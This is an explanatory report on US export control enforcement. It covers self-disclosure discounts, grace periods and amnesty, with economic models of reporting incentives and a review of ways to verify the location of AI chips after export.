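# Self-disclosure, grace periods and amnesty in export control enforcement

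## How export controls are enforced and where leniency enters

An export control is a legal restriction on sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad to certain countries or people, or for certain uses. Governments use these controls to keep weapons, and civilian products with military uses, away from rivals and hostile groups. Most controls require the exporter to get a licence rather than banning the export outright. A licence is the government's permission to send a given quantity of an item to a named customer for a stated purpose. An exporter who ships without a required licence, or breaks a licence's conditions, commits a violation.

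Enforcement depends heavily on exporters. Officials may see little more than a shipping declaration, while the firm knows what the product can do, who ordered it and what the customer wrote. Governments therefore give firms reasons to check their own sales and report violations, and they often ease new rules to give firms time to adapt. The main concessions are reduced penalties for self-disclosure, grace periods, suspensions and amnesties. All of them can backfire, because a firm that expects leniency later has less reason to comply now.

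Three departments administer export controls and sanctions in the United States. The Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover weapons and other defence articles. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions, which restrict payments to and other dealings with particular people, firms and governments. The Justice Department prosecutes crimes under all of these rules. One sale can break several of them, and each agency has its own policy on self-disclosure, as the law firm alert Crowell & Moring's *DOJ, OFAC, and BIS Issue “Tri-Seal Compliance Note” Focusing on Voluntary Self-Disclosures* (2023) points out. AI chips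 and chip-design software fall under the EAR, so BIS is the agency that matters most for them.

The EAR also apply outside the United States, to American goods that one foreign company resells to another and to some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Two German subsidiaries of the engineering company Robert Bosch made sensors and automotive software in plants that relied on equipment derived from American technology. Bosch needed US licences for these German-made products because it knew that the end users would be the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Huawei is on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. German customs officers would not have spotted the need for a US licence from the paperwork.

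### Civil and criminal liability

A civil violation of the EAR generally does not require bad intent. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for export controls, which dates from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Secretary of Commerce may penalise a person for each violation, and the basic violation is doing what the regulations prohibit or failing to do what they require. A few of the listed offences do have a mental element, such as handling an item while knowing of a violation, or acting with intent to evade. A crime requires that the person acted wilfully, which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. A company can therefore face a civil penalty because a clerk picked the wrong product classification, while a manager who made the same shipment knowing that it needed a licence can go to prison.

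Civil penalties can also be large. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million. According to Miller & Chevalier, the companies had moved assembly and testing of partly American-made equipment to South Korea after BIS added a customer to the Entity List. Their compliance staff then treated the finished machines as foreign-made under the "substantial transformation" test, which importers use to determine a product's country of origin but which does not appear in the EAR. It is debatable whether this was an honest mistake, since the companies moved the work to avoid losing business. But BIS did not have to prove motive, and it imposed the highest penalty the law allows.

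The statutory maximum is currently $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so the second limit applies to any transaction above roughly $187,000. The dollar figure, listed on BIS's *Penalties* page, dates from January 2025. It normally rises each year with inflation, but Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* explains that it did not in 2026 because a government shutdown had left the October 2025 price index unpublished, and without it there was no lawful basis for calculating an increase.

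BIS officials think the ceiling on fines is too low. David Peters, who heads enforcement at the bureau, argued this to Congress in February 2026 by comparing it with the cap under the arms-export rules (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026). That cap is up to $1.2 million per violation, according to the Lokmat Times report of the hearing. The difference matters mainly for small sales, because the current limit of twice the transaction's value already exceeds $1.2 million for sales above $600,000. *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (Office of Rep. Keith Self, 2025) describes a bill that would raise both parts of the formula, to $1.2 million or four times the transaction's value. Legislation to raise the fines was still pending in September 2026, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (Center for Strategic and International Studies,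 2026).

Each criminal violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. A convicted exporter can also have to forfeit the gross proceeds of the sale.

For many companies, the sanction to fear is the denial of export privileges. A person under a denial order may not take part in any transaction subject to the EAR, and other businesses may not take part in an export transaction subject to the EAR with that person. For a manufacturer that depends on American parts, a denial order could be worse than any fine. BIS can impose a denial as a civil penalty, after notice and the opportunity for a hearing. It can also issue a temporary denial order, without hearing the other side first, to stop an imminent or continuing violation. A temporary order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it, for up to a year if violations form a pattern. After certain criminal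 convictions, the Secretary of Commerce can deny privileges for up to ten years.

The government has five years to bring an export control case, civil or criminal. This is the default limit in federal law, which applies unless Congress provides otherwise (*The Legality of Retroactively Enforcing Limitations Periods Extensions*, 2025). In April 2024 Congress doubled the limit to ten years for the main sanctions statutes, but not for the statutes behind the EAR and the arms-export rules, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra.

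Several members of Congress have since tried to close the gap. A House bill of April 2026 would extend the export control period to ten years (Office of Rep. Ryan Mackenzie, *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). Mackenzie offered similar language in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). A Senate bill with the same aim went to the Banking Committee on 7 August (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026). None of these appears to have become law by early December 2026, so the limit is still five years. The length of the period matters to a firm that has just found an old violation, because if the firm stays silent and nobody else notices, it can no longer be penalised for that shipment once the period ends.

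### How violations come to light

A firm often discovers a violation before the regulator does. An internal audit turns up a shipment that should have had a licence, or a new compliance officer asks why a customer has two names. Carrying on with knowledge of a violation can be a further violation. Lawyers for Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, had found signs that one customer was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List, and had worked to end the relationship. Miller & Chevalier report that, according to BIS, exports to an associated entity after that point were separate violations. Cadence pleaded guilty in 2025, and its combined civil and criminal penalties and forfeitures came to $140 million.

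BIS can also look for violations itself. Under the U.S. Code it can demand books and records, issue subpoenas, run undercover investigations and inspect a foreign buyer before granting a licence or after the goods arrive. These inspections, called end-use checks, are the most direct way to learn whether a machine is where the exporter said it would be. According to a proposed amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June, BIS had 11 export control officers stationed abroad as of 2025. They had carried out more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries, but dozens of countries had no officer covering them. The head of BIS told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that he would like 30 officers.

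Exporters file electronic customs declarations for most sizeable shipments, and analysts can search them for signs of a possible violation, such as a product code that does not fit the buyer or a small trading company whose purchases jump just after a neighbouring country comes under controls. This method works best against careless firms, since a smuggler can lie on the form.

Tips come from competitors, banks and disgruntled staff, and some earn the informant a reward. According to a 2023 description of the programme by Crowell & Moring, the Treasury's financial crimes unit can award a whistleblower 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected in a case under the banking or sanctions laws, and may also be able to pay when the information leads to a related export control case.

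Mergers also expose old violations. A buyer's lawyers review the target's past sales because the buyer may inherit the liability, and the further back the government can pursue violations, the more they have to read. In its alert *Not So Fast*, the law firm Vinson & Elkins expects the longer limitations period for sanctions violations to complicate major transactions. Finally, violations come to light through the press and through private laboratories that take devices apart and publish what they find. A photograph of a restricted chip in the wrong country can start an investigation that no audit would have started.

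A firm cannot know which of these channels will detect its violation, or when, but it does know that their capacity is limited. Peters told Congress that the volume and complexity of misuse "plainly outpace our current resources", according to testimony released by the U.S. Department of Commerce. An agency short of resources has an obvious interest in getting firms to disclose their own violations.

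### Where leniency enters

Leniency can come at four points in the life of a rule, and what it buys depends on which.

A grace period is a fixed time after a rule is announced during which the conduct it will forbid is still allowed. It gives firms time to reclassify products, screen customers and rewrite contracts. If a rule took effect immediately, some firms would break it only because they were slow to adapt. In January 2025, BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips and some AI models. It allowed about four months for most of the rule, with full compliance due on 15 May. But buyers can use a grace period to stock up on whatever the rule will restrict.

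On 13 May, two days before the compliance deadline for the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS under a new administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Firms that had waited through the four-month grace period saved money that others had spent on preparations of little use. The rescission was mostly due to the change of administration, but a compliance officer asking for budget next time will have to explain why the firm should not wait.

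BIS does not always allow a grace period before a rule takes effect. Its November 2026 rule on remote access aims to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting the same computing power from data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day it was published and three days after it was filed for public inspection, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

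A government can officially suspend, or stay, a published rule while keeping it on the books, usually so that it can make a concession in a negotiation without making it permanent. BIS published its Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025, extending Entity List restrictions from the listed parties alone to any company at least half owned by listed parties. Within two months, BIS suspended the rule for a year in response to trade talks with China. In November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extra two months to the truce between the two countries.

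A stay is easy to issue. BIS extended this one in a short final rule, and the statute did not require public notice and comment beforehand. This ease is also a drawback, because little prevents another extension, and in the meantime the companies targeted by the stayed rule can keep buying or rearrange their ownership. An agency can get a similar effect without a stay by announcing that it will not enforce a rule. BIS has done this with the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had still not formally removed from the regulations by mid-2026, as Miller & Chevalier note.

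After a firm violates export controls, it may receive a smaller penalty for voluntary self-disclosure, which means reporting its own violation before the government learns of it from another source. In return, the government learns where the goods went, who the middlemen were, and which part of the rule people misread. Under the U.S. Code, BIS may consider a violator's record of cooperation in disclosing the violation when it sets penalties, and prosecutors have their own leniency policy for firms that report to them. Bosch disclosed its sales, paid BIS a civil penalty of about $36 million in June 2026, and faced no criminal charges.

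The right discount is hard to set. If it is too large, a firm can sell first and treat the reduced penalty as a cost of business. If it is too small, a firm that doubts it will be caught has little reason to disclose before the five years run out. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) describes BIS as emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry, so honest mistakes are probably a growing share of what firms have to disclose.

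Leniency can also come after many firms have committed violations, through an amnesty, which is a time-limited offer of reduced or no punishment to everyone who reports past violations of a given kind. The familiar examples come from tax collection. The case for an amnesty is strongest where a whole industry has misread the same rule for years and each firm keeps quiet for fear of being the first to admit it. An amnesty then lets firms correct their records, and the agency learns at once how much has leaked and to whom. Unlike a self-disclosure discount, which is a standing offer, an amnesty works only if firms believe that it will end and that punishment will get harsher afterwards. Firms that expect another amnesty in a few years can keep violating until it arrives. Competitors who paid for licences or turned the business down will also see the violators keep their sales.

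## Setting the discount for firms that report themselves

A firm weighs the certain cost of reporting against the risk of staying silent, so the right discount for self-disclosure depends mainly on how likely the government is to catch a silent firm.

### The reporting condition

Kaplow and Shavell set out the standard model in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), which they had circulated as a working paper in 1991. Arun Malik independently developed a parallel analysis and published it in 1993.

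Let *s* be the full penalty, *p* the chance that the government detects the violation if the firm stays silent, and *r* the reduced penalty for reporting. Suppose the firm cares only about its average cost. Silence then costs it *p* × *s* on average, so it reports if

*r* ≤ *ps*.

The firm can compare *r* and *ps* before deciding whether to break the rule, so it will break the rule only if its gain exceeds the smaller of the two.

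Kaplow and Shavell set *r* equal to *ps*, or very slightly below to break the tie. Violators then report, and a violation costs as much as it did without the discount, so the same firms break the rule. If *r* is higher than *ps*, nobody reports. If *r* is lower, violators report, but violations become cheaper, so a firm whose gain lies between *r* and *ps* now breaks a rule it would have obeyed without the discount.

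In this model, the best discount is 1 − *p* of the full penalty, where *p* is the probability that the government catches a violator. A government that catches one violator in five should take 80 per cent off, because a violator that doesn't report itself would pay only a fifth of the penalty on average. The weakest enforcers therefore offer the largest discounts.

The government gains because it no longer has to investigate the firms that come forward. Suppose there are 1,000 exporters, 100 of them violators, and the agency examines a fifth of them at $50,000 each. If the 100 violators report themselves, the agency examines a fifth of the remaining 900, which reduces the number of examinations from 200 to 180. This saves $1 million and deters as many firms as before. The agency cannot save much more, because if it examined a smaller share of the firms that don't report, *p* would fall and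 firms would have less reason to report. In export control, the bigger benefit is probably the information in the reports about buyers and middlemen, which the model leaves out.

Kaplow and Shavell point out that an agency that sets *r* well below *ps* to be safe could inspect a little less, still get every report, and deter exactly as many violations, since violators would pay *r* either way. With a very generous discount, the agency is therefore either giving up deterrence or paying for inspections it does not need. Kaplow and Shavell thought the opposite mistake was more common, because in practice the reduction was often modest even where the chance of punishment was well below one.

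They also considered several complications, some of which change the size of the discount. If examinations sometimes miss a real violation, as when an inspector visits the right warehouse but fails to recognise the goods, the effective chance of detection is lower and the discount has to be larger. If firms dislike risk, the discount can be smaller, because a cautious firm will pay extra to avoid the uncertainty. The discount should also shrink as evidence builds up, from a large reduction for someone who confesses when the police know almost nothing to a small one for someone who confesses when the case is nearly complete. This is a good reason to reserve the full discount for firms that report before the government has a lead.

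Reports also cost money to process. The agency has to handle every report, whereas without self-reporting it would penalize only the violators it caught. In Kaplow and Shavell's formula, self-reporting still saves money if *pc* exceeds (1 − *p*)*d*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *c* is the cost of an examination and *d* is the cost of processing a case. If the chance of detection is one in ten, an examination has to cost more than nine times as much as processing a report. This is plausible for a hidden sale to a weapons laboratory, but much less so for a wrong code on a customs form.

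All of this depends on the firm's estimate of *p*. A firm can lower that estimate when the audits it expected do not arrive, as *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) describes, and keeping the estimate from falling is a separate problem.

### An illustrative $10 million shipment

The following figures are illustrative. A company ships $10 million of equipment without the licence it needed. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction, $20 million, and the government halves it for firms that disclose. (The actual US formula is more complicated.)

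If the company considers only fines, it is choosing between paying $10 million for certain and taking a chance, *p*, of paying $20 million. Reporting makes financial sense only if *p* is at least 0.5. Few exporters can believe that the government will find half of all hidden violations, given how few officers it has to look for them. If fines were all that mattered, a 50 per cent discount would therefore attract hardly any firms except those that expected to be caught.

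A company that reports also has to pay lawyers and reconstruct old sales. Say this costs $1 million. Getting caught costs more than the fine, since the company may face criminal charges or lose its right to export. Say these additional losses come to $60 million and a company that reports avoids all of them. Reporting now costs $11 million and getting caught costs $80 million, so the company should report if *p* is at least 11/80, or about 0.14.

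For each chance of detection, the table gives the highest fine at which this company would still report and the discount from $20 million that this fine represents. The last column repeats the calculation with fines alone, leaving out the $60 million and the $1 million.

| Chance of detection | Average cost of silence | Highest fine at which reporting pays | Discount needed | Discount needed on fines alone |
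|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $4 million | $3 million | 85% | 95% |
| 0.10 | $8 million | $7 million | 65% | 90% |
| 0.14 (11/80) | $11 million | $10 million | 50% | 86% |
| 0.20 | $16 million | $15 million | 25% | 80% |
| 0.26 (21/80) | $21 million | $20 million | none | 74% |

A flat 50 per cent discount is right for only one row of the table. Companies stay silent if detection is less likely than in that row, and if it is more likely, the government gives away money for reports it would have received with a smaller discount or none. In this case, the discount needed also changes by four percentage points for every one-point change in the chance of detection. No agency knows how many violations it has missed, so none can estimate that chance to within a few points, which makes any flat percentage partly a guess.

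An overly generous discount weakens deterrence. At a detection chance of 0.3, staying silent costs a firm $24 million on average, and the 50 per cent discount cuts the cost of a violation to $11 million. The discount therefore tempts firms that would gain between $11 million and $24 million. A $10 million sale can hardly bring in that much unless it also keeps a valuable customer, so halving the maximum fine probably does little harm here. But an 85 per cent discount would cut the total cost of selling and then reporting to $4 million, and a firm with high margins might well make more than that.

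The $60 million loss from losing export rights or facing charges deserves more attention than the percentage discount. The calculation assumed that a company that reports is certain to avoid this loss. If it still has a one-in-ten chance of incurring it, reporting costs another $6 million on average and the threshold rises from 11/80 to 17/80, or about 0.21. To offset that, the government would have to cut the reduced fine from $10 million to $4 million, so it may be cheaper to guarantee that companies that report will keep their export rights and not be charged.

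Higher fines can also discourage reporting if the discount stays at 50 per cent. One of the bills before Congress would raise the ceiling to four times the value of the transaction, which in this case would make the maximum $40 million. A company that reported would pay $20 million plus its $1 million in costs, while getting caught would cost $100 million. The threshold would rise from about 0.14 to 0.21, because a company that reports pays half of every extra dollar for certain, while a silent one pays the whole dollar only if the government finds the violation. The higher ceiling would still deter more violations, but Congress would have to increase the discount along with it to get as many reports as before.

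### Firms with different chances of being caught

So far every firm has faced the same probability of detection, *p*, but in practice *p* varies between exporters. A large chipmaker files accurate customs declarations, employs people who may talk, and has competitors watching it. A trading company with two employees and a rented address faces none of these risks. Kaplow and Shavell mention that one reason some violators keep quiet is that they know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely.

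Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, found that under the best scheme, only violators who face a high enough risk of getting caught report themselves, and ordinary enforcement deals with the rest.

Differences in the risk of detection are a reason to offer a smaller discount than the one that would get every firm to report. In the $10 million case, suppose the chipmaker's chance of detection is 0.3 and the trading company's is 0.05. With a 50 per cent discount, the chipmaker reports and the trading company does not. To get the trading company to report, the government would have to cut the fine to $3 million. If every firm got those terms, the cost of a violation to the chipmaker would drop from $11 million to $4 million. The government would gain some reports from trading companies but would deter violations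 by chipmakers much less, and the chipmakers were already reporting.

Innes also found that offering any discount has an advantage. A penalty severe enough to deter the trading company may be excessive for the chipmaker, which is six times as likely to pay it. Over-deterrence does harm in export control because a frightened company may turn away lawful customers. A reduced penalty for reporting relieves firms that are easy to catch and keeps the full penalty in place for firms that are hard to catch.

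Raising the trading company's chance of detection seems a better use of effort than having the government offer larger discounts to firms that are harder to catch. Larger discounts for these firms would match each discount to the firm's chance of detection, *p*, but they would also reward firms for being hard to trace. Some firms would probably make themselves harder to trace to get the larger discount.

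If only firms that are easy to catch come forward, the reports will give a skewed picture of what is going wrong. Environmental law offers some evidence of this. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowers its punitive fines for firms that promptly disclose and correct violations they discover themselves, and it has cited the policy's record as a success. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) compared these violations with the ones that the agency's ordinary enforcement detected. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, more likely to involve a failure to report something and less likely to involve emissions.

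This fits the theory but does not prove it. Firms that audit themselves may commit fewer serious violations, or the discount may have been too small to persuade firms to report them. Either way, an export control agency should not judge its discount by the number of disclosures it receives, because one report of a diverted server shipment would be more valuable than a thousand reports of misclassified cables.

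### Concealment and repair

A violator can also lower its chance of detection, for example by routing goods through a shell company or splitting an order into small shipments. The model leaves this out. *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (Innes 2001) adds spending on such activities to the model. Firms that report have no reason to hide their violations, so self-reporting saves that expense. It can also let the government deter violations with less enforcement effort, because a firm cannot avoid a penalty that it pays when it reports.

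Companies that can hide a violation generally need a larger discount to report it, because hiding makes silence cheaper. In the earlier example of the $10 million shipment, the chance of detection is 0.2, silence costs $16 million and a 25 per cent discount is enough. If the company can cut that chance to 0.1 by spending $2 million on concealment, silence costs $2 million plus an average of $8 million, or $10 million. The government then has to lower the fine to $9 million, a 55 per cent discount, to make reporting as cheap as silence. The larger discount does not weaken deterrence, because hiding had already lowered the cost of a violation to $10 million.

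Once the company has spent the $2 million on concealment, it cannot get the money back by reporting, so only the remaining $8 million affects its decision. The fine would then have to be $7 million, a 65 per cent discount. A discount that large would persuade some firms that had already hidden violations to report them, but it would also make the next violation cheaper for every firm. The government does better to announce the smaller discount in advance, so that firms that intend to report don't spend money on concealment.

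The chance to repair harm early is another reason for a larger discount. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, noted that a polluter who stays silent cleans up only when the authorities catch it. Reporting a chemical spill early means it can be cleaned up sooner. An exporter that reports early can sometimes limit the harm too, by cancelling the next delivery, cutting off software updates or warning other suppliers about the buyer.

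There are two reasons for the larger discount. First, society gains from the repair, so accepting a few more violations can be worthwhile if more of them are repaired early. Second, repair costs the firm money. A firm that reports pays for it at once, while a silent firm pays only if the government catches it. If repair costs *m* and the chance of detection is *p*, the reduced penalty has to fall by (1 − *p*)*m* to leave the firm's choice unchanged. In the $10 million case, with a detection chance of 0.2 and repairs costing $3 million, the penalty falls by $2.4 million. This lowers the highest workable fine from $15 million to $12.6 million and raises the discount from 25 to 37 per cent.

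The argument applies only while the harm can still be reduced. Once a machine has spent three years in a foreign factory, most of the damage is done, and its maker can rarely get it back. So the extra discount should go to firms that report quickly, and it should shrink as the chance to limit the harm passes. A firm that learns of a bad shipment on Monday and reports it on Friday gives the government a much better chance to act than one that waits until the next audit.

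### Firms that would rather not look

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a violator knows what it has done, but a company often finds out only if it pays for an audit. Until then, perhaps only someone in the sales department knows, or nobody does. Under a fixed penalty, the company may be better off not finding out. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen 1994) identified this problem, and *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) developed it into a theory of how to structure penalties.

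Monitoring lowers a company's expected penalties by deterring some employees from breaking the rules, but raises them by producing evidence about those who break the rules anyway. The government may subpoena that evidence, or an employee may pass it on. If the second effect is larger, the company is better off without monitoring.

In an example from Arlen and Kraakman, five employees commit a violation if the company does not monitor them, and the government detects each violation with probability 1/5. If the fine is *F*, the company expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × *F*, which is *F*. With monitoring, only three employees commit a violation, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2. The company then expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × *F*, or 1.5*F*, plus the cost of monitoring. It therefore does not monitor, although monitoring would prevent two of the five violations. Raising the fine does not help,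 because 1.5*F* is larger than *F* whatever the fine is.

A discount can lead the company to monitor. In this example, the penalty for companies that monitor has to fall by more than a third, plus enough to cover the cost of monitoring. If monitoring costs a tenth of *F*, the penalty has to fall by 40 per cent.

The same thing can happen with the $10 million shipment. Suppose the government has a one-in-ten chance of finding the violation if the company doesn't know about it. The violation then costs the company $8 million on average. If an audit uncovers the violation, it also creates emails and worries staff, which raises the chance of detection to three in ten. Staying silent would now cost an average of $24 million, so the company reports the violation and pays $11 million. The audit has left it $3 million worse off, not counting the auditors' fees.

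Once the company knows about a violation, it needs no discount to report it, since even the full $20 million fine plus the cost of reporting would cost less than staying silent. But if an audit costs $1 million for each violation it finds, the fine has to fall by 70 per cent, to $6 million, before the company has enough reason to look. An agency that considered only what makes companies report known violations would therefore set the discount far too low.

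An audit also prevents future violations, which benefits the company and lowers the 70 per cent discount it needs. But not knowing about past violations may protect the company from part of the $60 million, because an export crime requires wilful conduct. That makes an audit even less attractive and raises the discount needed.

Arlen and Kraakman prefer to widen the gap by raising the default penalty. They propose a high default penalty and a reduced one for companies that monitor properly and report what they find. To get a company to report, the default penalty has to be at least the reduced penalty divided by *g*, the chance that the government will discover a violation the company already knows about. This is Kaplow and Shavell's condition with *g* in place of *p*. The default penalty must also be high enough to make monitoring worthwhile. The reduced penalty equals the harm done divided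 by the chance of detection under good monitoring, which keeps it large enough that companies still have a reason to prevent violations. Where a statute caps the default penalty, as US export law does, an agency that needs a wider gap has to lower the reduced penalty instead.

Instead of cutting fines, some governments have limited the use of a company's own audit findings as evidence against it. By the end of 1996, at least 18 US states had some form of this privilege for environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman think this is a worse solution. It can stop prosecutors from using the findings against the employees responsible, and it relies on enormous fines for the few companies that the government catches by other means. In export control, it would also defeat much of the purpose of disclosure.

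Arlen and Kraakman's own scheme has a different weakness, in that officials have to judge whether a company monitored well enough. If the standard is vague, companies may do too little or waste money on too much. But a rough standard is probably better than none, and it allows an agency to be fair to a company that ran a decent audit and missed something. Their scheme would give such a company the full reduction, even though it had nothing to report.

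The strongest argument for a large discount is that it encourages companies to audit themselves, so the discount should go only to those that do. Giving 70 per cent off to every company that reports would also reward those that found a violation by chance or knew about it from the start. The reduced fine should also have a floor. Arlen and Kraakman warn that if governments paid companies for reporting, some might encourage misconduct to collect both the profit and the reward. A reduced fine below the profit on the sale creates a milder version of the same problem. A company that makes $5 million on a shipment, then pays a $3 million fine and $1 million in costs, has still made $1 million from the violation.

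## Making the threat of detection believable

Kaplow and Shavell assume that the government commits to a chance of detection, *p*, and keeps that commitment. *Self-Reporting, Investigation, and Evidentiary Standards* (Gerlach, 2013) drops that assumption, which creates a problem for the standard model. If every violator reports, all the firms that stay silent are innocent, so the agency has no reason to spend money investigating them. Violators can foresee this, and if they expect no investigation, they have no reason to report.

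In the earlier example of 1,000 exporters, the agency still had to examine 180 firms after all 100 violators had reported. It would spend $9 million examining firms it knows to be innocent, which would be hard to defend at a budget hearing.

### Reporting when the agency cannot commit

The result depends on the order of moves. A firm first decides whether to break the rule and, if it does, whether to report itself and pay the reduced penalty. The agency then sees who has reported and decides how hard to investigate the other firms. Whatever it said beforehand, it will investigate only as much as is worthwhile at that point.

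Gerlach finds that without commitment, all violators report only if they get full amnesty and so face no penalty for reporting. More generous terms weaken deterrence. When a violation does great harm, society does better without a reporting scheme.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this happens. There are again 1,000 exporters, 100 of them violators, and the full penalty is $20 million. In this example, the agency examines more silent firms when it expects more violators among them, and the share it examines is always twice the share who are violators. With no reporting scheme, 10 per cent of the firms are violators, so the agency examines 20 per cent and a violation costs $4 million on average.

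An agency that could commit to examining 20 per cent would set the reduced penalty at $4 million, or slightly less, and receive all 100 reports. If it cannot commit, each report leaves fewer violators among the silent firms and gives the agency less reason to examine them. Firms stop reporting once the average cost of staying silent falls to the reduced penalty.

| Penalty for reporting | Violators that report | Share of silent firms examined | Average cost of a violation |
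|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 0 | 20% | $4 million |
| $3 million | 27 | 15% | $3 million |
| $2 million | 53 | 10% | $2 million |
| $1 million | 77 | 5% | $1 million |
| Nothing | 100 | 0% | Nothing |

Reports rise as enforcement collapses. The table also makes the scheme look better than it is by holding the number of violators at 100, when lower expected penalties would lead more people to break the rules.

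Whether the trade is worth making depends on the harm. Suppose each extra examination costs more than the last, so that the original 200 average $50,000. A $2 million penalty for reporting then cuts the examination bill from $10 million to about $2.4 million. If the lower penalty tempts ten more firms to break the rule, the saving is gone once each extra violation does more than about three-quarters of a million dollars of harm. (This ignores the value of the reports themselves.)

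In the standard model, the weakest enforcers should offer the largest discounts. Without commitment, a weak enforcer that raises its discount becomes weaker still.

Gerlach's result is awkward for export controls justified by national security, where the harm from one shipment can exceed any fine. Taken literally, it implies that BIS should offer no discount for the most harmful violations. That probably goes too far, because a report can identify the buyer and the route in time to stop the next delivery, and not every export violation is grave. The safer inference is that where the harm is great, the government should spend money on detection before it offers bigger discounts.

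In practice, those who stay silent always include some violators because, as Innes found, violators who are hard to catch don't report. BIS therefore always has someone to look for, but it will look where it expects to find them, among small trading companies and shell buyers. A large chipmaker whose peers all report might reasonably expect to be left alone. The commitment problem is therefore likely to be worst among the established firms that submit most of the disclosures.

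### What could bind BIS

Gerlach's agency is free to stop investigating at any time. A real one can tie its hands to some extent.

Congress can make the threat of detection more believable by funding inspectors who have no other job. Each additional inspection then costs the agency little, so it will carry out inspections that it would not have paid for one at a time. BIS has few such inspectors abroad. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) judges that even this would not fully close the gap in resources, which it attributes to a relatively small budget and outdated technology. Annual funding also does little to convince a firm that inspections will continue for the five years its violation stays punishable.

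BIS could also publish a target, such as checking a random 5 per cent of licensed shipments each year, including those of firms with clean records, and then publish how many it checked. A promise to enforce vigorously doesn't bind the agency, because nobody can tell when it has broken it. Congress can also add pressure. In December 2026 it was investigating whether Nvidia's chip sales had broken export rules (Hallas 2026, *Moolenaar blasts Nvidia lawyer’s ‘conflicting’ testimony to House committees*).

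The threat is also more believable because BIS will want firms to keep reporting in future years. If it stops checking, firms will eventually notice and stop reporting, so it has a reason to keep checking. But this works only if firms can see the checks, and only the parties involved see an end-use check in a foreign warehouse. The officials who save money by cutting checks may also have left by the time firms stop reporting.

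Better information may be more effective than any of these promises. Gerlach's problem arises when the agency has to treat silent firms as a group. A tip or an alert gives the agency reason to suspect one firm, which is then worth investigating even if 99 per cent of the others are innocent. Tools that produce such leads therefore both raise *p* and make the threat believable.

### Inspections and chip verification

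In the example of the $10 million shipment, with a 50 per cent discount, the company reports once its chance of detection reaches about 0.14. More officers and end-use checks raise that chance if the inspectors recognise what they see. In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the accused allegedly staged an inspection using non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, while one of them posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. If officers visit a quarter of buyers and staging fools them half the time, the chance of detection is 0.125, so the company in the example does not report.

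An agency with a fixed staff has to choose between many quick checks and a few thorough ones. *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003) builds this choice into a model of competition enforcement. In the model, larger teams are more likely to prove a case, but the agency can open fewer cases, and a team below a minimum size proves nothing. If resources are very scarce, the agency cannot credibly threaten to prove guilt, and leniency stops producing confessions. An agency with 11 officers for the whole world runs this risk.

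Avellar and Grunewald look for ways to check on AI chips without a large increase in government staff. They rate ten methods that exporters, outside auditors or BIS could introduce within about a year. These are the ones that bear most directly on where the chips are and who has them:

| Method | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample of chips through shipping documents | Low | Forged papers, obscure ownership |
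| Visiting the data centre | High | Cost, staged equipment |
| Inspecting by live video | Medium | AI-generated footage |
| Asking the owner to send back randomly chosen chips | High | Swapped serial numbers, replicas |
| Timing a chip's replies to servers at known locations | High | Rerouted signals, no use before installation |
| Stricter customer checks before export | Medium | No view of what happens afterwards |

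Random returns are attractive because a small sample can reveal diversion. BIS would name chips by serial number, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or trade office. If an owner has diverted a tenth of its chips, a random request for 20 has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one diverted chip. The burden on honest owners is modest, since data centres already swap out failed chips. However, embassies would need secure storage and staff who can spot a fake.

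The timing method estimates a chip's location from how long a signal takes to travel. A chip that answers a server in Singapore quickly enough must be near Singapore. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip's built-in software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is already developing a version. An evader could use faster private cables to make a distant chip look close, or take over one of the servers, so an alert is better used as grounds for an inspection than as proof.

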